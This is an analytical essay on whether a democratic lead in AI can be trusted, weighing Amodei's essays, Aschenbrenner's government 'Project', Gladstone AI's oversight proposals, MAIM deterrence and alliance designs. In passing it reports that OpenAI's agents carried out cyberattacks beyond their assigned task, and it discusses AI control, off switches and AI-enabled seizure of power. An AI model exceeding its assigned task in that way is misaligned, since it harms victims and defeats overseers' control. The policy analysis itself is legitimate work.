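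Congress would have to pass the laws, and the president could veto them. An amendment needs no presidential signature, but it normally requires two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Courts would interpret the new rules, and the executive would have to obey their rulings. The taboo would depend on governments being willing to accuse the strongest member of their own coalition. The United States also does not belong to the International Criminal Court.

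AI companies could act without waiting for any of these institutions. Amodei suggests they publicly promise not to stockpile military hardware, not to let single individuals use huge amounts of compute without accountability, and not to turn their products into propaganda. Such a promise constrains a president only if the company keeps it under pressure, and Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon has tested whether a company will.

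Current Affairs, a left-wing US magazine, called Amodei's view of good democracies against bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic" and described the US president as an imperialist who had invaded one country and was trying to starve another. Supporters of the president's policies would reject that description, but the complaint does point to a gap in Amodei's position. His hard line concerns what democracies do to their own people. He sets few limits on how a democracy with a decisive lead may treat other countries, apart from treating some offensive uses of autonomous weapons as crimes. The fourth condition covers how such a democracy treats other countries.

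### Two scenarios without American abuse

*2028*, from May 2026, compares a scenario in which the United States has a commanding lead with one in which the race is close. In neither scenario does the United States abuse its lead. In the favourable one, Anthropic expects the best systems to reflect democratic values and the growing coalition to promote AI that protects civil liberties. In the unfavourable one, the United States fails by leaving gaps in its export controls, and authoritarian governments carry out the repression.

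Anthropic sets aside one front of competition, "resilience", meaning a country's ability to "sustain political stability through the economic transition". Even if the paper had covered it, stability is a poor measure of liberal democracy. A one-party state that kept order during mass unemployment would score well, while a democracy whose voters removed several governments in a row might score badly.

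The paper's standard for who should lead is similarly loose. Anthropic wants "democratically elected governments" to be responsible for the rules of AI. An electoral democracy with weak courts could meet that requirement, and Orbán's government in Hungary would have claimed that it did.

In the favourable scenario, the "breathing room" for writing the rules lasts until 2029 or 2030. The president elected in November 2028 will take office the following January, so most of that time would fall under an administration that nobody can yet identify. The scenario credits the Trump administration with spreading American AI around the world but doesn't discuss what its successor might do with the result.

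Anthropic wrote the paper to win support for tighter controls, action against distillation and exports of American AI. A company asking officials for these policies has little reason to dwell on how they might abuse the results, and Amodei had covered that danger four months earlier. But a policymaker who read only *2028* would not learn about the dangers of an American lead, which the paper omits while discussing the danger of a Chinese lead at length.

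### Amodei's proposed limits on the US government

Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, turns his January concerns into proposals for US law. He warns that AI could give a government enormous power while "routing around existing mechanisms of democratic oversight", perhaps quickly or in secret, so he wants the protections in place beforehand.

Amodei would require autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. He suggests that judges or a legal review panel could hold an "off switch", or that developers could train the systems to seek out and respond to legitimate authority. He would also ban fully autonomous weapons inside the United States, including in police work.

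Amodei wants to close a gap in US privacy law that lets government agencies buy the large amounts of data Americans share with private companies, such as internet providers, and analyse it in bulk for surveillance or law enforcement. The practice is older than powerful AI, but AI would make it far more revealing.

Finally, a person or organisation facing adverse government action, such as a prosecution or a regulatory case, would have a right to AI at least as capable as the government may use in that case. Amodei suggests basing this right on the constitutional guarantee of due process, the Sixth Amendment right to a lawyer, or the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. The right would correct a small part of an imbalance he warned about in January, when he said that evenly matched powers could still each repress their own people because "the populations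 don't have powerful AI to defend themselves".

The proposals vary in how well they would withstand a president who opposed them.

| Proposal | Who would have to adopt it | What could still work if the executive resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Off switch held by judges or a legal panel | Congress and the military | The switch, if the executive cannot remove it |
| Weapons trained to respond to legitimate authority | Developers and the military | The weapons' refusal, if nobody retrains them |
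| Ban on domestic use | Congress | Officers who refuse orders, and later prosecutions |
| End to bulk data purchases | Congress | Companies that refuse to sell |
| Equal access to AI advice | Congress, agencies or courts | A stronger defence, if the government obeys the verdict |

The off switch is the most promising safeguard because a judge could stop a weapon without the president's cooperation. The executive would still own the hardware and employ the engineers, so the designers would have to make the switch very hard to disable. Training a weapon to refuse unlawful orders would restore a check that human soldiers provide, since they might refuse such orders. In a constitutional crisis, though, two officials may each claim to be the legitimate authority, and whoever trained the weapon would have influenced which one it obeys.

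Amodei also anticipates political abuse of AI regulation. He wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only for four named risks and with protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". He does not think AI can safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies", and he wants AI companies to divide power internally more than private firms usually do. One example he gives is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

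### Whether anything would bind the largest member

The June essay also changes the requirements for joining the coalition. Amodei wants to ensure that the most powerful nations are democracies, "or at least that strong protections exist against AI-driven ...". The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit less closely aligned countries that met its standards. Every member would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards similar to those he proposes for the United States.

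On a strict reading, the United States would not yet qualify. Its agencies could still buy bulk data when Amodei wrote, and equal access to AI advice was only a proposal. He doesn't discuss this problem. The coalition could give founding members time to comply, or exempt its largest member from a rule it applies to everyone else.

He promises that each nation will keep "full authority over its own affairs". The plan includes no vote, inspection, court or expulsion procedure to enforce the ban on repression. The only penalty it implies is exclusion from the shared supply chain, which would be a weak threat against the United States unless the allies that make chips and chipmaking tools acted together.

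Such a loose arrangement has practical advantages. Few governments would join a body that could overrule them on policing or defence, and a pact between sovereign states could start quickly. NATO's founding treaty has no expulsion procedure either, and the alliance has lasted since 1949. But it has lasted without always keeping its members democratic. Portugal was a dictatorship when it helped found NATO, and Greece remained a member under military rule from 1967 to 1974.

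Commitments between members are no more secure, because nobody would be responsible for ruling on breaches. Amodei offers partners no assurance against decisions such as the 2026 US restrictions on foreign access to Anthropic's models, so the coalition would depend on the United States continuing to find its promises worth keeping.

### Slowing down and talking to China

In January, Amodei had called substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" because authoritarian countries would continue regardless. He saw room only for "a slight moderation". He argued that chip controls could delay the autocracies for a few years, and that democracies could use that time to build AI more carefully and still win comfortably.

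By September, Amodei (2026) went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and because OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two spent on making AI systems do what people intend could greatly reduce the risk of disaster.

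Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators working inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, which Amodei acknowledged would be considerably harder, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Proposing this was still a change from January, when he called himself "generally a skeptic" about international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons.

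The plan still depends on the coalition keeping a lead. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would not accept a slowdown that let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he still wanted chip restrictions and measures against model theft and distillation. In 2024 the lead was mainly a way to set terms for the world. Now the coalition would also give up part of it for safety, which partly answers Tegmark's fear of a race that nobody can control.

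Amodei's language may make an agreement with China harder to reach. Falcucci, in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, doubts that Beijing will negotiate after being called "authoritarian", a "grave danger" and "militarily existential". He would start with dangers both sides recognise, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which Amodei mentions. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated", and asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances.

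Neither the US nor the Chinese government welcomed the plan. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's state-run Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to preserve American "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies face legal obstacles and require government support, so the plan depends heavily on who is president. Trump's refusal isn't evidence that US democracy is failing, though, because an elected president is entitled to turn down a company's plan.

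The evaluators depend less on the US government, because companies can admit them voluntarily. Anthropic committed to doing so unilaterally, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators with such close access might notice if a company was training a model for an unlawful government purpose, although Amodei gave them the narrower job of checking safety practices and reporting incidents.

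Abuse by governments is less prominent at the start of the September essay than it was in January. Amodei opens with loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption, but doesn't list the seizure of power, which was one of January's five main categories. Amodei (2026) returned to the role of government in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed principles for AI legislation, listed voluntary actions Anthropic had taken towards them, and wrote that AI's risks depend partly on "the societies that govern it".

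### The conditions Amodei addressed

Amodei gives most attention to the condition that the lead must not undo democracy, which he addresses directly in both the January ranking and the June proposals. He pays less attention to whether the United States will remain liberal while it leads. He notes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies, but he doesn't estimate the risk in the United States or consider how several changes of president might affect that risk. He largely takes for granted that the country is liberal at the start and will keep its promises to partners.

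Most of Amodei's remedies need Congress, the courts or the executive to act, but the danger is that these same institutions will fail. His best defence is that Congress could require an off switch or end bulk data purchases while it still works, and a later president would then have to overcome those obstacles. But Amodei also complained in January that US policymakers had largely rejected even chip controls and modest regulation, which are easier to pass, so they may not adopt his harder remedies in time.

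Anthropic also has a financial interest in the debate. The Decoder reported that the company filed a draft for a stock-market listing in early June 2026, shortly before the policy essay appeared. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when its chief executive proposed to slow it, and that the company was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. He questioned whether the industry should regulate itself at all. According to The Decoder, other critics have cited Anthropic's $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, whose software helps US immigration authorities track migrants.

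This interest explains some of his positions better than others. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, and a slower race could help whichever company is ahead. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, however, would reduce what Anthropic can sell to the US government. Amodei replies that Anthropic has publicly disagreed with government policy despite warnings that doing so could bring unfavourable treatment. He adds that the company's valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. That rise also suggests that speaking out had not yet hurt the company much.

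### The argument that there is no other counterweight

Amodei's strongest reply to these doubts is that nothing else can stop AI-powered autocracies. In January he wrote about arming democracies, "I simply don't think there is any other way." He argues that a country would need AI of similar power to defend itself against AI-directed drones, cyberattacks and propaganda. Nuclear weapons might not be enough, because AI could help an attacker find submarines or manipulate the people who operate the weapons. Democracies that held back for fear of their own governments could end up at the mercy of foreign governments.

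In the earlier formula, he gives the alternative a very low value, so the entente is worth the risk even if the chance of a liberal United States is modest. But the argument shows only that democracies need powerful AI, not that one member of the entente must hold most of it or that one president should command it. His own fear that too few people will control it is a reason to spread control more widely.

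Amodei's September proposal also weakens the claim that there is no other way. If he thinks an agreement with China is worth attempting, Chinese domination is no longer the only alternative to the entente, and relying on a liberal United States requires more confidence that the country will stay liberal.

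## Aschenbrenner and the case for a US government project

Amodei wants neither governments nor companies to have sole charge of AI. Aschenbrenner expected the US government to take command of it and saw no better option. In *Situational Awareness*, his chapter "The Free World Must Prevail" argues that democracies need the lead, and "The Project" describes the government effort that would secure that lead.

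### The lead as a weapon and as a safety margin

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead of 20 to 30 years is worth. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army in 1991 and ample time to dig in, but the US-led coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and 292 lives, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and 20,000 to 50,000 lives. He argues that billions of automated scientists and engineers could fit decades of military progress into a few years, so a lead of one to three years could be worth as much as the coalition's was.

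He thinks this advantage would hold even against a nuclear power. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, tiny drones could sabotage an enemy's nuclear forces, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile. Fearon's doubts about a first strike apply here. If Fearon is right and China keeps a working deterrent, it would not have to accept American terms.

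Aschenbrenner also wants the lead to provide time for safety. The leader could use part of it, for example by pausing for six months during an "intelligence explosion", the rapid improvement he expects once AI does AI research. A country with a two-year lead would still be 18 months ahead after such a pause, but one with a two-month lead would fall behind. Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average, so a six-month pause would use up nearly all of today's lead unless the gap widened first.

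### The Project and its coalition

Aschenbrenner finds it absurd that a government would let a start-up build superintelligence, and compares this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. He expects something short of outright nationalisation. It might resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, with AI companies and cloud providers more or less voluntarily forming a joint venture with the government. Congress would provide trillions of dollars. A few hundred researchers would move to a secure site and accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave. Private companies would develop civilian uses once the initial danger had passed.

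He expected the Project to be under way sometime between late 2026 and 2028, the intelligence explosion to follow in 2028 or 2029, and superintelligence to arrive by 2030. On that schedule, one president might set up the Project and another might be in office when it produces superintelligence. He writes that the country will need the government in this role "regardless of the Administration".

The inner coalition would include Britain for Google DeepMind, Japan and South Korea for the chip supply chain, and other democratic allies for their industry. Aschenbrenner says the allies would also provide "helpful checks and balances", but he doesn't explain how. A wider group of countries, including non-democracies, would get the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and a promise that the coalition would not use it offensively against them. They would give up their own superintelligence projects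 and accept limits on AI with military uses. Once it was clear that the United States would win, the coalition would make China an offer too, with a guarantee not to interfere in its affairs.

The timing weakens the offer to China, because Beijing would have to rely on an American promise when Washington least needed Chinese cooperation. The smaller countries would be in a similar position after giving up their own projects. Aschenbrenner expects the United States to enforce the arrangement but describes no way for anyone to enforce it against the United States. His plan therefore depends heavily on the fourth condition, that the United States is rule-bound.

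### How the forecasts have fared

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026), a blogger's assessment, scores his forecasts before discussing the politics. Separating the two is useful because accuracy about computing power does not guarantee accuracy about governments.

Aschenbrenner expected world investment in AI to rise from about $150 billion in 2024 to about $500 billion in 2026. The Brookings figure of nearly $286 billion for US private investment in 2025 fits that forecast, though the two aren't directly comparable. He also predicted alarming demonstrations, such as an AI hacking important systems on its own. The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in the Hugging Face incident came close to this. China has remained a competitor, as he warned, but American accusations have mainly concerned chip smuggling and distillation rather than the wholesale theft of models and research secrets he predicted.

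His political forecasts have been less accurate so far. By late 2026 the leading US companies had not merged, and Anthropic had filed a draft for a stock-market listing. The government had loosened the chip controls that he considered prescient. The nearest thing to a national project was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI. According to Improve the News' *Trump Launches Genesis Mission AI-Powered Scientific Initiative*, supporters call it a "Manhattan Project-level" effort that unites scientists, companies and universities. Critics say that Trump's AI orders consolidate control over information and amount to a surveillance state. The mission did not put the companies' most advanced models under government command.

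Aschenbrenner's forecast of a government project runs to the end of 2028, so it could still come true. But events since 2024 suggest that the executive may instead gain influence over private AI companies through licences, contracts and informal pressure. Without a formal project, Congress might never vote on the money, and the Senate might never question the person in charge.

### Dictators, chief executives and presidents

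Aschenbrenner describes how obedient machines would free a dictator from the fear of coups and uprisings. Millions of robotic police could patrol the population while loyal AI systems checked each citizen for dissent, using near-perfect lie detection. Most importantly, he writes, the robotic military and police could be "wholly controlled by a single political leader".

He applies the same reasoning to the heads of AI companies. He thinks that if private companies develop superintelligence, individual chief executives could plausibly "literally coup the US government". They wouldn't need their employees' cooperation, because AI would be doing most of the employees' work.

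Aschenbrenner does not apply his argument about perfectly obedient robots to a US president. He comes closest when he writes that it will be difficult for anyone to resist "the terrible temptation to use this power", and then hopes that the country can rely on the wisdom of the Framers of the Constitution. But the argument applies however a leader came to office, because such robots would follow an elected commander-in-chief's orders as readily as a party secretary's.

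Aschenbrenner prefers government control because the Constitution, the courts and the habits of a liberal democracy have lasted for hundreds of years, whereas AI companies' special governance structures "collapsed the first time they were tested". He probably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days. Aschenbrenner adds that the US military could already seize power if it wanted to, and that Americans do not manage this danger by giving private companies nuclear arsenals.

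This is a strong argument against leaving superintelligence to an unelected chief executive, but a weaker reason to trust the Project. The military's record of restraint comes from human forces, and one of the checks he lists is that generals can refuse illegal orders. Obedient machines would remove that check. Merging the companies would remove another, because an independent company can turn down a government contract much more easily than a division of a national defence project can.

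### Constitutional checks on a secret, fast project

Courts can act quickly when they get a case. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court ruled against him in less than two months. But that seizure was public, and the owners opposed it. Companies that had joined the Project willingly would have little reason to sue, and outsiders might not know enough about it to do so. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the plaintiffs could not prove that the government would intercept their own communications.

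Congress would have the most influence at the start, because a president could hardly hide trillions of dollars in spending. The Manhattan Project was small enough to hide from most of Congress and, as Aschenbrenner points out, from the vice-president. To avoid repeating this, he suggests that the Senate confirm the AI project's key officials. The powers to control spending and confirm officials both weaken once the data centre is running and the officials are in office. Elections might come too late, since he expects the most dangerous period to last about a year.

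The nuclear chain of command guards against unauthorised use of the weapons, but a US president can order their use without anyone's agreement. Codes and two-person rules confirm that an order is genuine and stop a junior officer from acting alone. A similar system for superintelligence could stop a rogue engineer or a foreign spy, but protection against a dangerous president would still depend on officers recognising an unlawful order and refusing to carry it out.

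Secrecy and speed therefore weaken the courts and elections most. Congress could still act, provided it set its conditions before paying for the Project.

### Oversight proposals from Gladstone AI

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) are much less confident in existing institutions. The brothers run Gladstone AI, a US consultancy, and spent 12 months interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence professionals and constitutional lawyers. They want the United States to stay well ahead of China, and they set out how a national project could work. But they write that the checks on which American democracy depends "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence", and that a political appointee on a four-year term could end up with more power than any leader in history.

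Harris and Harris want checks in place from the beginning, because nobody could fix an excessive concentration of power afterwards. They ask how many people should have to independently approve a major decision, and how to verify the instructions that staff give to the AI. They also say that nobody should use a highly persuasive model alone, and that the project should be able to stop if there is a serious security breach, if the AI looks too difficult to control, or if oversight is in danger of failing.

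They also want supervisors to speak to researchers directly and constantly. They report that some AI companies use policy staff to filter what the government learns. Researchers would have to report problems and would be protected when they did. The Department of Energy might own the project, but most of the specialists they consulted doubted that the government could run it from day to day. The government would supervise the project generally and closely monitor security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

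These rules would make it harder for a director or a small group of staff to misuse the AI, but would do less to stop a president. Harris and Harris want project leaders to answer to elected representatives, as the military answers to civilians. This leaves open what happens when the president and Congress disagree.

Their funding plan could also weaken Congress. Private investors would help pay for developing more capable AI in return for a share of the profits, while the government would pay for security, control and oversight. If Congress cut off the money, it might therefore disable the safeguards before it slowed development.

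### Who could enforce safeguards against the executive

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) identifies four priorities and seven safety features to reduce the risks if the US government takes direct control of AGI development. Safeguards for such a project could include a board with binding authority, independent audits and protection for staff who dissent, though a hostile president would test each of them differently.

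A board can bind the project's director only if the president cannot replace its members at will. Congress could try to protect them from removal by law, but in 2020 the Supreme Court struck down such protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an agency with a single director. A board that could overrule the president on a military programme would also face the objection that the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief.

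Auditors would need access to classified information, but the executive grants security clearances and decides in practice which documents to hand over. If it refused, an auditor who worked for Congress could at least report the refusal, and legislators could then hold up funding or appointments, whereas an auditor inside the project might lose both the access and the job.

Protected dissent was tested in August 2019, when a US intelligence officer filed a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine. The administration at first withheld it from Congress, but legislators received it about six weeks after it was filed. The House impeached Trump and the Senate acquitted him. In April 2020 Trump dismissed the inspector general who had handled the complaint, saying he no longer had full confidence in him. Supporters said the president was entitled to choose such officials, and critics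 called the dismissal retaliation. The complaint reached Congress, but it went through an official whom the president could remove.

*Liberty by Design* argues that new laws will not be enough to control an executive with superintelligence unless oversight and enforcement also improve. It suggests that legislators and judges use AI to check how the government uses AI. A secret project would make this harder. Aschenbrenner expects openly available models to lag a couple of years behind the leading ones, so Congress would need to secure the right to use the Project's best models before the Project pulled ahead.

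### Whether the threat of sabotage replaces American restraint

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, reject a US Manhattan Project because they expect rivals to attack it. Dan Hendrycks is an AI-safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the AI data company Scale AI. They call their alternative Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival seeking a monopoly on power would sabotage the attempt, perhaps by secretly degrading its training runs or, in the extreme case, by attacking its data centres. They argue that expecting such sabotage would deter every power from trying.

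The project that Hendrycks and colleagues criticise would gather chips and researchers in a desert compound. Satellites could easily spot it, and a large fraction of the top researchers would be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that Beijing would wait for the United States to give it orders or lose control of AI. Harris and Harris provide some support, since everyone they spoke to agreed that the United States couldn't hide such a project's energy use. But they conclude that Washington should actively delay China's programme while securing its own, though the published version of their report redacts much of the detail about how. Even Aschenbrenner thinks the incentives for first strikes will be "tremendous", at least initially.

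If deterrence works as Hendrycks and colleagues expect, no country gets a decisive lead, and an illiberal US president would have no global monopoly to abuse. V_I in the earlier formula, the value of a lead held by an illiberal United States, would no longer include world domination. China would also have the means and the motive to prevent a decisive US lead without help from Congress or the courts. Deterrence would therefore reduce the reliance on American restraint in relations between the great powers.

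The threat of sabotage changes much less inside the United States. China might sabotage a project that threatened its survival, but it would have no such reason to stop the US government from using AI to watch Americans. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves warn that AI surveillance could make a totalitarian regime unshakable. A government could probably build such surveillance without coming near the level of AI that would provoke an attack. The danger of sabotage could even give a president a reason for more secrecy and emergency powers.

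Deterrence also requires restraint. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend clearly communicated steps of escalation, more transparency about data centres, and building them far from cities. The United States would have to accept that its own data centres remained vulnerable, and avoid attacking Chinese projects that posed no comparable threat. The president would make many of these decisions, often in secret, so the plan depends less on how a president would use a monopoly than on how they would handle a standoff. It also leaves room for an American lead short of a monopoly, since Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep the Western world at the forefront of AI.

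### Whether such writing creates the race

*Against Aschenbrenner* accuses *Situational Awareness* of the "securitisation" of AI, a term in international relations for presenting an issue as a threat to survival, which then justifies extraordinary measures. Aschenbrenner says his main claim about the Project is descriptive. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls it "performative", arguing that describing the world as a contest for national survival makes that contest more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears, who argued in 2023 that countries failed to remove existential threats in the twentieth century because they put defending the nation ahead of protecting humanity.

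Harris and Harris describe Aschenbrenner's series as influential. In November 2024, five months after it appeared, a commission that advises Congress on China formally recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, which is some evidence of influence but doesn't prove that he caused the recommendation. Harris and Harris also report that China announced a trillion-yuan investment in AI infrastructure within days of a $100 billion commitment to Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project. They read this as a sign that China may already be racing, but it could also have been a reaction to the American announcement.

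The critique matters for American democracy as well as for relations with China. People who believe the country's survival is at stake may accept secrecy and emergency powers they would otherwise reject. The argument for a government project could then weaken the constitutional checks that are supposed to make the project safe.

The best reply is that the incentive to race exists whether or not anybody writes about it. Aschenbrenner points out that the United States and the Soviet Union could agree to cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of weapons, so neither could gain much by cheating. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, a country could gain everything by breaking an agreement with a secret crash programme. Hendrycks and colleagues likewise consider a voluntary moratorium unworkable, because militaries want the capabilities it would forbid and nobody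 could verify compliance. On this view, silence would leave people less time to prepare without preventing a race, and Aschenbrenner expects a late, hurried project to be more chaotic than an early one.

This reply depends on his assumption that a short lead would be decisive. If nuclear deterrence survives, or rivals can sabotage a breakthrough, countries gain less by cheating on an agreement, and the agreement becomes easier to keep. The reply also justifies only an early warning, and that warning can include the danger from a president. Aschenbrenner complains that almost no one has worked out how the Project's checks and balances would operate, but he largely leaves that work to his readers.

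## Alliance proposals and US government policy

Aschenbrenner left most of the design of his alliance to others. Think tanks had been drafting such designs since at least 2020, and the Biden and Trump administrations have each put parts of them into practice. An alliance's membership rule can show whether democracy is a real requirement or only the reason given for the plan.

### Four designs for a technology alliance

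In October 2020, Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine, the head of CNAS, proposed a group of 12 "techno-democracies" in the Foreign Affairs article *Uniting the Techno-Democracies* (2020). This "T-12" would meet informally, as the G-7 does, and would include the United States, Japan, South Korea, India, Israel, Canada, Australia and five European countries. Eight days later, CNAS published a more detailed plan, *Common Code* (2020), written with a German and a Japanese institute. It proposed a group of ten countries, plus the European Union without a vote.

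The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress created and Eric Schmidt chaired, called for an "Emerging Technology Coalition" in the chapter *A Favorable International Technology Order* of its March 2021 final report. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) is the only one of the four proposals designed mainly around dangerous AI.

| Proposal | Who may join | What members share | What they deny to others | Rule for a member that stops being democratic |
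|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Fontaine | Liberal democracies with advanced economies and leading technology sectors | Information on supply chains and security risks, joint research | Chipmaking equipment, at a later stage | None |
| CNAS | Large, technologically broad economies committed to liberal democracy and human rights | Funding for chip factories and digital infrastructure | Chipmaking equipment, to China | None among its 13 recommendations |
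| NSCAI | "Like-minded" allies and partners | Research, data, training, aid for digital infrastructure | Sensitive technology, through export controls and investment screening | None among the coalition's seven tasks |
| O'Keefe | Most states that accept the commitments | Access to advanced AI, computing capacity, possibly cash | AI chips, cloud computing, high-risk models | None, though a state could be out for breaking safety standards |

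An informal group can exclude a member without a written rule, as the other G-8 countries did when they suspended Russia in 2014 after it annexed Crimea. But they were responding to an attack on a neighbour rather than to Russia's domestic politics. The G-8 could also continue without Russia, whereas a technology alliance could hardly continue without the United States. CNAS's plan would make exclusion even harder, because the alliance's members would decide by consensus and the accused government would have a vote.

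Another approach is to admit only countries that seem certain to remain democratic. An earlier proposal for a "concert" of democracies, published by Carnegie Council, required members to be so committed to rights that a return to autocracy would be practically unthinkable. It contrasted this with the Community of Democracies, founded in Warsaw in 2000, whose looser test had let in Afghanistan, Bahrain and Jordan. But even a strict entry test relies on a forecast, and Hungary would probably have passed it in 2005, before its democratic decline.

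In CNAS's *Transcript from Common Code* (2020), recorded 13 days before that year's US presidential election, Fontaine said the idea could take root under either Trump or Biden because the rivalry with China would continue under both. The rivalry did continue, but agreement between the parties about China is no evidence that either will respect courts and legislatures at home. At the same event, Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, said democracy was also under growing pressure inside democratic societies. She wanted a coalition that would write democratic rules for technology, rather than one whose members were chosen for their technological capacity.

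NSCAI came closer to considering the danger at home. Its list of five parts of the authoritarian challenge included democratic backsliding in states whose governments might be tempted to use digital tools against liberal values. The remedies in that chapter are mostly foreign aid, technical standards and joint research. Elsewhere in the report, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2021), the commission recommended risk assessments, audits and ways for people to seek redress when government AI systems harmed them. These would help against a careless agency, but a president who wanted to misuse AI would be in charge of most of the officials doing the audits.

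The international part of NSCAI's plan also needed steady American support. It relied partly on USAID, the US aid agency, which the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. Supporters and critics of that decision disagreed about whether the agency was wasteful or valuable, but no foreign partner could have prevented the closure.

O'Keefe proposes the most developed enforcement system. International experts would inspect members, and members would assess one another, as they already do in the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering. Offenders would risk losing access to advanced chips and models. But he expects the most influential members, such as the United States, to police the others through intelligence, law enforcement and diplomacy, and nobody has equivalent tools to use against the United States. His standards also cover only catastrophic risks, so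 a member could comply with all of them while using AI to spy on its own citizens.

O'Keefe acknowledges that his plan works best if private companies build most frontier AI, because governments may be reluctant to regulate their own projects. If Aschenbrenner's government project came about, the country with the most powerful AI would therefore be the hardest to hold to the plan's rules.

Soon after the 2020 election, Steven Feldstein, a former US official for democracy and human rights, questioned the idea of a small club. His *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise?* said such a group would leave out "swing states" such as Indonesia, Kenya and Brazil, where much of the competition with China takes place. He also thought that denying technology to China and promoting democratic norms required different structures, and that a single group would struggle to do both. Unlike the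 designers of such groups, he saw American politics as an obstacle. He argued that President Trump had borrowed China's methods when he tried to ban TikTok and pressed for its sale to a politically favoured US company, and that the United States had to settle its own direction before it could lead credibly.

### OpenAI's "democratic AI"

AI companies also took up the idea. In July 2024 Sam Altman argued in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between a democratic AI led by the United States and its allies and an authoritarian one, with "no third option". *Sam Altman issues call to arms* (Ma, 2024) lists his four steps as better security, far more data centres and power plants, a "commercial diplomacy policy" covering export controls and foreign investment, and new international bodies to set norms. Altman credited the American lead to a political system that had freed companies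 and academics to innovate. He therefore acknowledged that the plan relied on that system, but the dangers he described all came from foreign governments.

In May 2025 OpenAI turned the argument into an offer to foreign governments, called OpenAI for Countries. OpenAI (2025) promised to help partners build data centres, provide their citizens with a customised ChatGPT and set up funds for local start-ups. In return, partners would invest in Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project in the United States. OpenAI defined democratic AI by principles such as letting people choose how they direct AI, preventing governments from using it to "amass control", and ensuring free competition.

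This definition covers how people use AI, not how a partner country chooses its government. The announcement contained no political test for partners. The first partner was the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies that bans political parties. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* still described the programme as "rooted in democratic values". The deal included a one-gigawatt data centre in Abu Dhabi, Emirati investment in the American project and nationwide access to ChatGPT. When OpenAI published its security principles for the programme, Sherwood News pointed out that the UAE and Saudi Arabia were both monarchies with histories of human rights violations. One of the principles was to build a coalition for "U.S.-built democratic AI", a phrase that makes it easy to assume AI is democratic because it was built in the United States.

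OpenAI argues that access itself does good. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote in Fortune (2025) that the programme helps countries determine their own future in AI, since most cannot afford to build a competitor. According to The Next Web's *Sam Altman renews his ‘democratic AI’ pitch*, Altman holds that a technology reflects its makers' values, so spreading a democratic version abroad is a security measure. This is plausible for individual users, since a student in Abu Dhabi may get franker answers from ChatGPT than from a model that Chinese censors have approved. It is less plausible for the host government, which can use the same computing power for policing and surveillance unless the contract prevents it.

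### Whether the race argument is a sales pitch

The argument is also useful to the companies that make it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* collects evidence going back to 2017, when Altman reportedly warned US intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars in government money to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. A political fund launched by the same firm and OpenAI's president raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that it said would help China.

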